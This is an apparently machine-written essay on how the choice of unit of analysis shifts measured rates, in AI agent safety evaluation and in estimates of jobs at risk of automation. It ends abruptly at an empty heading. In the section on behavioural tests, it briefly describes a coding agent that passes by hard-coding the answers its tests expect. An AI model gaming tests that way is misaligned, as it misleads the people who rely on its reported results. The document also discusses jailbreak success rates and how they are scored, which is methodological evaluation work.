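# How the choice of unit of analysis changes conclusions in AI safety measurement

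## What a unit of analysis is and how it changes a rate

A unit of analysis is what a researcher counts once when calculating a rate. It may be the person or the household in a survey of internet access, or the driver, the journey or the kilometre in road safety. Trochim, in *Unit of Analysis*, a page of an online textbook on research methods, calls it the major entity that a study analyses, and adds that the analysis determines the unit. A researcher can use the same file of test scores to compare children, or average the scores for each classroom and compare classrooms.

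British transport figures for 1990–2000 show how the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Aircraft had 0.05 deaths per billion kilometres travelled and cars had 3.1, which makes flying about sixty times safer. But flying is about three times more dangerous when measured by journey, with 117 deaths per billion journeys against 40 for cars. Both comparisons are correct. They differ because a flight covers far more distance than a drive, so its risk is spread over many more kilometres.

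The choice of unit also affects measurements of AI. Estimates of the share of jobs open to automation differed largely because some researchers rated whole occupations, which gave 47%, and others rated the tasks within them, which gave 9%. An evaluator testing whether an AI system is safe also has to choose whether to count single actions, whole conversations, requests or users, and whether to test a model alone or a finished product.

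Statisticians also use "unit of analysis" in a narrower sense. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* (Parsons, Teare and Sitch, 2018) applies it to analyses that overlook dependence between observations, as when someone treats ten measurements of one animal as ten animals. That mistake concerns how much evidence a study has, which is a question that comes after the choice of what to count.

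### The units of AI evaluation

In this field, a model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and returns only text. A scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. An agent is the two together. The scaffold passes an instruction to the model, the model outputs a request for a tool such as a web browser or a code runner, the scaffold runs the tool and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats until the work ends. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes agents in much the same way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, states explicitly that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold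 and the model working together.

From smallest to largest, the usual units are these:

- A step is one action or model call within an agent's run.
- An attempt is one try at an item.
- An episode is one complete run of an agent, from instruction to final state.
- An item is one question, request or assignment in an evaluation. Evaluators may try the same item many times.
- A system is a model together with its scaffold and the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests.
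- A deployment is a system in use, with its particular users, field of work and human oversight.

The boundaries between these units are not always clear. For a chatbot, an attempt may be a single prompt and reply, while for an agent it is normally a whole episode. Studies also differ in what they count as a step. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts an agent's thought, its action and the result as three steps, where earlier work counted them together as one iteration. One mistake in a run of 30 iterations is a failure rate of 1 in 30 by the older count and 1 in 90 by the newer one.

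Repeated attempts and separate items are also easy to confuse. *Measured or Real?* (2026) distinguishes units from replicates. For a language model, the unit is the benchmark item, and a replicate is one repetition of the measurement with different instruction wording and a different order of answer options. The goal is to find each item's average over its replicates. Testing 100 items under five such variations therefore gives 500 scores but only 100 units.

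### Three rules for moving between units

An aggregation rule turns results for small units into a result for a larger one. Most AI evaluations use one of three rules. Let p be the probability of some event, good or bad, in each small unit, and assume that the events are independent across units.

| Rule | Result for the larger unit | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Average | p | The share of steps or attempts that fail |
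| At least one in k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | The chance that something goes wrong, or right, at least once |
| All N | p^N | The chance that every step or attempt succeeds |

The event fails to occur in one unit with probability 1 − p, and in all k units with probability (1 − p)^k. The second formula subtracts this last probability from 1 to get the probability that the event occurs at least once.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The chance of an episode with no mistakes is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of episodes contain at least one. An evaluator could truthfully report that 99% of steps were safe, or that 37% of episodes were. Episodes average one mistake each, but about 37% have none, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. The same calculation applies to a "100-year flood", which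 has a 1% chance of happening each year and a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century.

A hundred steps is a realistic length for an episode. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), eight pairings of a model with a scaffold each worked through 100 research tasks, and the 800 episodes averaged 92.3 steps. If each step had a 1% chance of a mistake, about 60% of episodes of that length would contain at least one. To keep mistakes to 1% of 100-step episodes, a developer would need a mistake rate of about 0.01% per step.

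The same formulas apply to repeated attempts at an item. Success at k attempts (pass@k) is the share of items on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and success on all k attempts (pass^k) is the share on which every attempt succeeds. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all of three attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three is about 98%. The two measures are equal for a single attempt, and the gap between them grows with each additional attempt.

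When a "success" is a harmful answer that an attacker gets from a model, the first measure becomes attack success at k. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, plots hypothetical curves for attacks that work 1%, 3% and 5% of the time. The formula puts the chance of at least one success at roughly 10%, 26% and 40% after ten independent attempts, and at 63%, 95% and 99% after a hundred. Small differences in single-attempt success rates can therefore look large at ten attempts and shrink again at several hundred, when all three attacks are close to certain to have succeeded at least once.

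All of this assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue of real agents and attackers. Without independence, a 1% per-step failure rate over 100-step episodes still means an average of one failure per episode, but the failures could all fall in 1% of episodes, with every step failing, or be spread across every episode, with exactly one in each.

### When a change of unit matters

Changing the unit of analysis often changes a rate without changing any decision. Suppose two agents each take 100 steps to finish an assignment, and fail in 1% and 2% of steps. If each agent's failure rate is constant and failures are independent, 63% of the first agent's episodes and 87% of the second's contain at least one failure. The per-episode rates look far more alarming, but the first agent is safer by either measure. The ranking stays the same for any number of steps k that both agents share,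 because the per-episode rate, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises with the per-step rate p.

The choice of unit can determine whether an agent meets a fixed threshold. Suppose a company will release an agent only if its failure rate is below 5%. The same agent with a 1% failure rate per step passes if the company counts steps and fails by a wide margin if it counts episodes. If the company sets the 5% limit without specifying a unit, whoever chooses the unit later also decides whether the agent passes.

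Changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two systems only if they differ in some further way that one unit captures and the other misses. The simplest such difference is the number of steps they take. Suppose one agent fails in 1% of steps and needs 100 steps per episode, while another fails in 2% of steps but needs only 20. The first agent is twice as safe per step, but it fails in 63% of episodes and the second in only 33%, so the second is safer per episode. Uneven performance across items can also reverse a ranking. An agent that solves every item half the time has a higher average score, at 50%, than one that always solves the same 40% of items and never solves the rest. If an item counts only when the agent solves it three times out of three, the first agent scores 12.5% and the second still scores 40%.

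A change of unit counts as a reversal only if it changes a verdict, such as whether to release a system, or the order in which systems rank. If a rate goes from 1% to 63% but the same system still ranks first and the same release still goes ahead, the new unit has changed only how the result is described.

### Matching the unit to the claim

Which of these units is correct depends on the question, so a single study may need different units for different questions. *Thinking Like a Researcher*, a social science textbook, gives the example of crime in a city. A researcher comparing neighbourhoods would use the neighbourhood as the unit, one comparing homicide with robbery would use the crime, and one studying why people offend would use the offender.

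The right measure for an AI system also depends on the claim. For a claim that customers can rely on an agent every time, the natural measure is success on all k attempts, which Anthropic recommends for that purpose. Success on at least one of k attempts fits better when one good answer is enough, as when a programmer can try several suggestions and keep the one that works. A safety claim about an attacker who can retry at will needs the same measure, because the attacker also needs only one success. The rate per step is right for a manager who must staff a review desk. At 10,000 steps a day with 1% of them faulty, reviewers should expect about 100 faults a day, regardless of how the faults are distributed across episodes.

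In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the context of use. They compare two medical advice tools built on identical models. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it answers. A test of the model alone gives the same result for both tools, so it cannot show which is safer. They conclude that a claim about deployment needs evidence from deployment, or at least a reason to treat the scaffold and the context as fixed. That seems right, and tests of the bare model can still support claims about the bare model.

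*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) goes further and argues that for agents the relevant unit is now the agent in its environment. One of its examples, though, makes a stronger case for better scoring than for a new unit. Two coding agents pass every test, one by repairing the fault and the other by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. The unit is one episode for both agents, and a scorer that read their edits as well as the test results would distinguish them.

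The unit of analysis is often confused with the scoring method and the threshold, because studies tend to change several of them at once. The unit is what gets counted as one case, the scoring method determines whether that case is a failure, and the threshold is how many failures are too many. Changing any one of these alone can change the result.

Scoring alone can change a rate substantially. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three procedures for scoring jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Across the same eight attack methods and three models, the procedures gave mean success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%. The same model was the most vulnerable under all three, but the ranking of the attack methods changed. Someone who compared a 68% rate per attempt from one laboratory with a 20% rate per episode from another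 might attribute the gap to the unit of analysis when it came entirely from the scoring procedure.

Even with the same metric, a ranking can depend on which units are counted. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows this outside AI safety, with models that predict missing links in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, by ranking the true answer among many candidates. Li compared two models, ConvE and DistMult, by the chance that the true answer outranks a wrong one. DistMult led on the candidates that the benchmark keeps, but ConvE led when Li added the candidates that it leaves out. Under a different metric, which rewards ranking the true answer near the very top of the list, DistMult led both times. ConvE and DistMult were the only pair, out of 15 pairs of models, whose order the added candidates reversed, and the reversal disappeared when Li reweighted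 those candidates to be as well connected as the original ones.

A single combined score also depends on choices that it doesn't show. Suppose a test mixes harmless requests, which a model should answer, with dangerous ones, which it should refuse. A model that answers everything scores 90% if nine in ten requests are harmless and 10% if one in ten is. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that any combined score assumes a share of unsafe items and a weight for each kind of error, neither of which comes from the data.

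Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate to work unsupervised. The threshold for an acceptable score can therefore depend on the intended use, even when the unit of analysis and the score stay the same.

A reversal can be attributed to the unit only if the scoring, the set of cases and the threshold stay the same. Published evaluations do not always allow that comparison. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a review of agent safety evaluations, warns that risks per tool call, per turn and per minute are not comparable until the unit is fixed. Fifty-three of the evaluations it covers either count only whole runs, episodes or tasks, or state no budget for the unit they use,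 so readers often lack the k that the formulas need.

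## Occupations or jobs: why estimates of automation risk ran from 47% to 9%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, scored whole occupations and put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from the same expert judgements but scored individual workers' jobs, and got 9%. The change of unit explains only part of the gap. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, varied the unit and the statistical model separately in Austrian data and found that changing the model made the larger difference.

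Both headline figures are shares of workers. But Frey and Osborne's method gives all cashiers the same score, so either all of them count as high risk or none do. The method of Arntz and colleagues can classify one cashier as high risk and another as lower risk if their duties differ.

All these estimates depend on what experts in 2013, or in the Austrian case in the winter of 2017–18, thought machines could do or would soon do, so they are no guide to what current AI can do.

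### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. They merged its entries to match official employment statistics, which left 702 occupations that covered about 97% of US employment.

They then worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing ones whose labels they felt sure about. For each occupation, they read the O*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they judged all of its tasks automatable, and a 0 otherwise. In *Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the method, Coelli and Borland (2019) counted 37 occupations labelled 1.

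Next they chose nine O*NET ratings to stand for "engineering bottlenecks", meaning abilities that machines still lacked. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity, while social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

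They used the labels and the ratings to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a new case is to belong to a category. Theirs was a Gaussian process classifier, which can fit curved relationships and interactions that a simple linear model misses. It computes a number f from an occupation's nine ratings and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, an f of 3 gives 95% and an f of −3 gives 5%.

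Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and comparing its predictions with the other half, over a hundred random splits. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a random occupation labelled automatable gets a higher score than a random one labelled not automatable. It averaged 0.894, against 0.827 for a linear model and 0.5 for guessing. They then applied the classifier to all 702 occupations, including the original 70, and some scores contradicted the labels. For example, the experts had considered waiters' work not automatable, but the classifier rated it automatable (Osborne and Frey, 2018, *Automation and the future of work*).

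Finally, they defined a probability above 70% as high risk and one below 30% as low risk, and added up 2010 employment in each group. The high-risk occupations had 47% of workers, the low-risk ones 33%, and those in between 19%.

Bookkeeping clerks scored 98%, which means the classifier was almost certain that bookkeeping belonged with the occupations labelled automatable. It does not mean that machines could do 98% of a bookkeeper's tasks, or replace 98% of bookkeepers. Because the score was above the 70% cutoff, every bookkeeping clerk in the country was counted in the high-risk group.

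Coelli and Borland doubt the labels. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1, meaning automatable, although their O*NET task list includes interviewing workers, supervising audits and advising management. The ratings for perception and manipulation also had the opposite of the expected relationship with automation. Occupations that needed more manual dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, even though Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as a bottleneck.

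Frey and Osborne estimated what could technically be automated over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and they acknowledged that their method captured no variation within an occupation.

### How Arntz and colleagues reached 9%

Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title often do different work, and that many workers in "high-risk" occupations spend part of their time on tasks hard to automate. To measure this, they used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills that asks workers how often they do tasks such as selling, training others or solving complex problems. They converted the answers into rough shares of working time.

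Arntz and colleagues estimated how the existing occupation scores related to what individual American workers reported in a survey, without collecting new judgements about what machines could do. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker could match any of several of the 702 occupations. They entered each worker once for every possible score and fitted a regression. They then gave more weight to the scores closest to the regression's prediction for that worker, and repeated the process until the weights stopped changing.

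The regression was fractional, meaning that the outcome could take any value from 0 to 1. Its predictors were the worker's tasks, along with sex, age, education, income, test results and features of the job and the employer. Arntz and colleagues used it to predict a score for each worker, then counted the workers who scored at least 70%. In the United States, 9% of workers reached that threshold. The average score was 38% and the median 35%, so the typical job was well below it. Across the 21 countries they studied, the share at high risk ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

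They illustrated the problem with two occupations, using another US survey with finer occupational codes. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks had a score of 98%, but only 24% of them could do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a score of 92%, but only 4% worked without either.

These examples support different criticisms. Bookkeeping clerks differ from one another, since about a quarter work without contact with people, but retail salespeople hardly differ in this respect. If contact with people protects a job from automation, then the 92% estimate for retail salespeople was too high for the whole occupation, and Frey and Osborne could have corrected it without changing their unit of analysis.

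Arntz and colleagues call their approach "task-based", but its unit is the individual worker's job, and it uses tasks only as predictors. It includes no ratings of whether a machine could sell, negotiate or fill in forms, unlike later studies that scored the exposure of single tasks to language models. A score of 40% for a job therefore does not mean that machines could do 40% of its work.

The job scores also depend on the assumptions behind the occupation scores. Occupations in which people spend a lot of time training others tend to have low scores, so the regression gives a lower score to a bookkeeper who trains colleagues. The idea that training colleagues would protect that bookkeeper is a guess based on comparisons between occupations.

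In a closer comparison, *Revisiting the risk of automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), a follow-up paper, found that the share of US jobs at high risk fell from 38% to 9% when the analysis accounted for the different tasks within occupations. The 38% is their occupation-based estimate, as Das Progressive Zentrum's *No need for automation angst but automation policies* explains, and it matches the average score of 38% only by coincidence. So nine of the 38 percentage points between 47% and 9% were not due to the change of unit.

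The change of unit may not explain all of the remaining 29 points. In the 2016 version of this analysis, Arntz and colleagues compared the original occupation scores with predictions from their fractional regression. If they did the same in 2017, the statistical model changed along with the unit.

### Frey and Osborne's reply

Nedelkoska and Quintini published another estimate before Osborne and Frey replied in April 2018. Their OECD working paper, *Automation, skills use and training*, put 14% of jobs in 32 countries above the 70% line, or more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Like Arntz and colleagues, they scored individual jobs, but they used finer occupational codes and predictors closer to the original bottlenecks.

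GeekWire reported that Nedelkoska and Quintini argued they captured more of the variation within occupations, with 4,656 individual observations compared with 70 in the earlier study. Those observations were of workers, though, and the judgements about what machines could do still came from the same 70 labelled occupations.

Osborne and Frey argued that variation within occupations probably matters little. They wrote that a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same job everywhere, and they found it hard to believe that differences among workers such as truck drivers could explain a drop from 47% to 14%. They had no data to support this, and they complained that the OECD hadn't published any evidence against it.

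Later survey evidence counts to some extent against assigning every worker in an occupation the same automation risk. In *Training, Automation, and Wages*, Falck, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the tasks reported by more than 90,000 workers in 37 countries to score how automatable each worker's job was. The average score was 46%, and scores within an occupation had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Finer occupational codes did not reduce that spread, so broad job categories do not explain it. However, Falck and colleagues took their ratings of how automatable each task is from Frey and Osborne's work. They showed that people in the same occupation report different tasks, but did not show that a machine could replace some of those people and not others.

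Osborne and Frey also objected to the use of sex, age, education and income as predictors. They pointed out that, by this method, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The regression results of Arntz and colleagues support this point, although sex itself has little effect. If a job would otherwise score 50%, the score falls by less than one percentage point when the worker is a woman, and to about 38% when the worker has a university degree rather than the lowest level of schooling.

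One could defend using education and income as clues to duties that the survey missed, since a highly paid accountant probably does less routine work than a lower-paid one. But in that case, task variation alone cannot account for the 9%. The OECD study left out demographic variables, which Osborne and Frey suggest may be why it found a higher share of jobs at risk.

The median job in the OECD's distribution had a 48% probability of automation, a substantial risk that is not apparent from the low headline figure of 14%.

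Their last argument about the unit was that firms redesign work to suit machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. An unusual mix of tasks therefore may not protect a worker from automation. The argument is weaker support for using the occupation as the unit, because jobs can also change in ways that keep people employed. Arntz and colleagues cite research which found that during earlier computerisation, workers mostly stayed in their occupations and shifted towards tasks that complement machines.

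### What a 70% cut does to different distributions

Much of the disagreement depends on how the risk scores are spread. Frey and Osborne's scores cluster near 0 and 1, while those of Arntz and colleagues are closer to the middle.

Suppose half of all jobs score 90% and the other half 10%. The average is 50%, and half of the jobs are above a 70% cutoff for high risk. Now suppose the scores follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Only 9% of jobs are above that cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, both distributions would put half of all jobs at high risk.

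The real estimates follow a similar pattern. In the OECD study, 32% of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%, so lowering the cutoff from 70% to 50% would raise the share at high risk from 14% to 46%. The two-peaked scores are less sensitive over that range. Coelli and Borland recalculated the US figure with slightly different employment data and got 64% with a cutoff of 50%, 48% at 70% and 31% at 90%.

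A regression also pulls scores towards the average when its predictors explain the outcome poorly. If the predictors explained nothing, every worker would get the average score of 38%, and no job would count as high risk. A low share of high-risk jobs can therefore mean that researchers cannot tell which jobs are exposed, rather than that few are. Coelli and Borland suspect a similar problem here. They attribute most of the gap between 47% and 9% to the survey's 39 broad occupation groups, which blur the differences between occupations, rather than to variation within occupations.

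Osborne and Frey defend their two peaks by pointing to the classifier's accuracy on labels they had held back from it. They argue that since it was mostly right, its confidence deserves some trust. But they rely on the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Squeezing every score into the range from 40% to 60% without changing the order would leave the AUC the same, yet no occupation would be above 70%. The held-back labels also came from the 70 occupations the researchers had picked because they felt sure about them, so accuracy on those is weak evidence about the other 632. Coelli and Borland think the two peaks are most likely an artefact of the type of model and the nearly even split of the labels.

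### Separating the unit from the model

Lorenz and colleagues asked 35 experts about roughly a hundred of the most common occupations in Austria. Twenty-one of the experts were machine learning academics and specialists, and 14 represented Austrian companies. They answered yes or no to whether technology would substitute for an occupation's characteristic tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years. Lorenz and colleagues then linked the answers to PIAAC data on individual workers.

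The yes/no model was a logistic regression that used only the 45 occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed, with 16 rated yes and 29 rated no. The fractional model used the average answer for every occupation. For example, 63% of the experts said yes for accountants, so accountants were left out of the yes/no model but entered the fractional model as 0.63. Both models use the same S-shaped curve to turn a worker's characteristics into a score, so they differ in the answers they use.

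| Model | Expert agreement required | Tasks assigned to each worker | Share of Austrian jobs above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 90% | The worker's own | 57% |
| Yes/no | 75% | The worker's own | 45% |
| Yes/no | 50% | The worker's own | 24% |
| Fractional | None | The worker's own | 12% |
| Fractional | None | The occupation's median | 20% |

Using the fractional model, Lorenz and colleagues found that 20% of jobs were at high risk when they gave every worker the median tasks for their occupation, and 12% were when they used each worker's own tasks. Changing the unit therefore lowered the share by 8 percentage points. Switching from the yes/no model to the fractional one, with each worker's own tasks in both, lowered it from 45% to 12%, a drop of 33 points and about four times as much.

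Part of the model's effect comes from leaving out the occupations on which the experts disagreed. When Lorenz and colleagues brought these back in by lowering the required agreement to 50%, the yes/no model gave 24%. So excluding them accounted for 21 of the 33 points, and treating a divided opinion as a yes or no accounted for the other 12. Frey and Osborne also labelled only the occupations they felt sure about, which probably raised their figure too.

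The 70% line also means something different in each model. In the yes/no model, a job scores above 70% if it closely resembles the jobs that the experts agreed would change. In the fractional model, it has to resemble occupations for which more than 70% of the experts said yes, and only 18 of the roughly 100 occupations they rated met that standard.

The order of the broad occupational groups barely changed between the two models, and clerical workers had the highest risk in both. A government using either model would offer retraining to much the same groups first, but its choice of model would affect whether it prepared for disruption to half of the workforce or a tenth.

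Lorenz and colleagues did not run the yes/no model with median tasks for each occupation, which would have been the closest match to the 2013 method. The unit might matter more or less under that model. The nearest substitute is an older estimate by Bowles, who applied the US scores to Austria's mix of occupations and got 54%. That is nine percentage points above the 45%, but Bowles's figure also depends on different experts and a different question.

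There are other reasons not to apply the four-to-one ratio to the United States. The 35 experts were recruited partly through personal networks. They considered whether an occupation's tasks would change significantly within ten years, while the American labels were based on whether existing technology could do all of them. Lorenz and colleagues also had to fit their models on German workers and then apply them to Austrians, because only the German data had detailed occupational codes. Their 45% is therefore close to the American 47% partly by luck. Their result does show that the choice of model can produce a gap this large even when the unit of analysis stays the same.

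Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower estimates more plausible, partly because the fractional model performed better on unseen data, with a correlation of 0.68 against slightly more than 0.6 for the other model. The advantage is modest, and the correlations measure success at different tasks, since one model predicts average opinions and the other clear-cut labels.

### What happened to employment

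None of these studies predicted how many jobs would disappear by a given date, so employment figures cannot prove any of them right or wrong. But if the scores are informative, employment should have grown more slowly in occupations with high scores.

Coelli and Borland tested this with US data for 2013 to 2018. Employment in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high risk grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The full range of probabilities predicted employment growth better than the high-risk label did. Employment in an occupation with a 100% probability of automation grew by 6.6 percentage points less than in one with 0%, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006).

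Most of this link disappeared when the analysis accounted for an older classification, which sorts occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. The difference fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The older categories alone were more informative. Employment in routine cognitive work, such as clerical jobs, grew by only about 1%, while the other categories grew by 11% to 12%. The two approaches overlap a good deal, with 81% of routine cognitive employment in the high-risk group, compared with 12% of non-routine cognitive employment.

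Employment in some high-risk occupations instead rose sharply. The number of personal care aides, for example, grew from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in those five years. Hyee, in a later OECD publication, also reports that automation did not yet seem to have caused a net loss of jobs. Five years is a short time to test a claim about "a decade or two", and employment depends on much besides technology, including demand for care.

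Coelli and Borland compared occupations with one another, so their test provides no evidence about how much jobs differ within an occupation. A similar check of the 9% would require following individual workers to see whether those with low scores kept their jobs more often than colleagues in the same occupation. Germany surveyed its PIAAC participants again after three and a half years, but Falck and colleagues used those data to study whether job training lowers a worker's score.

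## From task scores to whole jobs and projects

Frey and Osborne scored occupations, and Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers' jobs. Most researchers studying exposure to current AI score single tasks and then average the scores for each occupation. They must decide how much a partly exposed task counts and how to combine task scores into a score for the whole job. Either decision can change which workers appear exposed.

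### How an exposure index works

The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated the tasks that O*NET lists for each US occupation. They called a task exposed if access to a large language model would at least halve the time a worker needs to do it, with no loss of quality. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how later studies reused these ratings and repeats the best-known result, that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half. Both percentages come from the same scores, with different thresholds.

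Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the usual arithmetic. Each task gets a score β:

- β = 1 if a general-purpose AI system can halve the time by itself.
- β = δ if halving the time would take extra software, a deeper connection to a company's systems, or the ability to interpret images.
- β = 0 if AI cannot halve the time.

By convention δ is one half. The exposure of an occupation is then a weighted average of its tasks:

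exposure = Σ (share of working time spent on the task × β)

Suppose a clerk spends half the week drafting letters, which a chatbot can speed up by itself. Another 30% goes on updating records, which AI could speed up only with access to the company's database, and 20% on meeting clients, which AI doesn't help with. The clerk's exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. That doesn't mean AI would save 65% of the clerk's time, since an exposed task may still take half as long as before.

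Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, also average over working time, but they count a task only if people already use Claude for it at work. They give full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. In March 2026 this gave 33% for computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 94% from the 2023 scores. Both figures use much the same tasks and averaging, so most of the gap comes from the difference between what AI could speed up and what people use one company's models for.

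For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure on their measure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth from 2024 to 2034. The 2023 scores alone show no such link. This is weak support for the measure, because the projections are only forecasts.

### The weight for software that does not exist yet

Mouchel and colleagues rated O*NET's 18,796 pairs of occupation and task again, using seven models that anyone can download. They gave each model news reports and research passages about the task, along with facts about the workplace. One version of their index averages the seven models equally. The other weights the models so that the scores follow observed Claude usage more closely. They then varied δ and counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, in millions:

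| Weight δ | 2023 scores | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

At the conventional weight of one half, the index fitted to Claude usage gives six million fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores, but at a weight of zero or a quarter it gives more. The equal-weights version gives more exposed workers than the 2023 scores at weights up to one half, and fewer from three quarters upward.

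The reversal comes from how the raters used the middle category. In the 2023 scores, 41.4% of tasks are in the middle category and only 13.5% are in the top category, which covers tasks that AI can speed up by itself. The newer models put 12% to 24% of tasks in the middle category, and six of the seven put more than 13.5% in the top one. A high δ therefore raises the 2023 count far more than the new count.

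The cutoff at 0.5 adds to the effect. If every task in an occupation needs extra software, the occupation scores exactly 0.5 when δ is 0.5, and none of its workers count because the score must be above the cutoff. Raising δ to 0.75 makes all of them count.

In every row of the table, the raters scored tasks and the researchers counted workers by occupation, so the unit of analysis explains none of these differences. The ranking of occupations also depends on the weight, δ. The rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the fitted index is 0.92 when δ is one half, but 0.54 when δ is zero.

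Mouchel and colleagues call δ a normative choice that no data can settle, which seems right for an index with no date attached. But someone measuring what workers can do this month has good reason to give no credit for software that nobody has built, while someone planning for the next decade should give it a good deal of credit. Stating the date would narrow the range of reasonable values for δ, though not to a single number.

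The choice of rater matters too. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and co-authors applied the 2023 instructions with three newer models, average exposure differed 3.6-fold across the models. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. The seven raters in the new index are fairly small models judging what much larger ones can do, and Mouchel and colleagues did not check the labels against outside human ratings. Their study is better evidence that the count is sensitive to δ than that any one count is correct.

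### When tasks depend on each other

Using a weighted average means assuming that a firm can hand over each task separately. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if work does not really break down into tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

Mouchel and colleagues account for bottlenecks within each task but not between tasks. Their raters split a task into two to five parts and label the whole task by the part that takes up most of the time, so a small piece of drafting can't make a mostly physical task count as exposed. An occupation's score is then an average over its tasks, which gives a bottleneck task no special weight.

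*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of the output is the product of the qualities of the tasks, so one task at zero makes the whole output worthless. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a worker does ten tasks at a quality of 0.9 each, the average is 0.9, but the product is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

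In their model, when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the rest. Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the worker has eight hours. Spending four hours on each gives an output of 4 × 4 = 16. A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 3, lower than the worker's 4. The worker spends all eight hours on the other task, and output rises to 3 × 8 = 24. An exposure index might score this job at 0.5, yet the worker's remaining task has become more valuable.

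Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that linear indices overstate displacement when tasks complement each other in this way. The conclusion also depends on demand. If each worker produces 50% more but customers don't buy more, the firm needs fewer workers, however valuable their remaining task is.

Dependence between tasks can also lead firms to give more work to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The firm could have AI do the middle three tasks in a row, with a person checking only the report. Demirer and colleagues call this sequence an AI chain. A longer chain still needs only one check, but the whole chain is less likely to succeed.

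A firm may give AI a task that a person does better, because when AI does several steps in a row, a person can check only the final result. Suppose a data scientist can find the data for a report in 10 minutes, but would need 15 to check data that AI found. If that were the only task, the person should do it. But suppose also that AI gets the analysis and report right in 90% of tries, and that each try takes the person 30 minutes to check. If AI retries until the report is right, checking takes an average of 30 ÷ 0.9, or about 33 minutes, and finding the data by hand brings the total to 43. If AI also finds the data, and gets that right 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds in 81% of tries. Checking then takes an average of 30 ÷ 0.81, or about 37 minutes, which saves the person about 6 minutes overall.

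### A job with ten tasks

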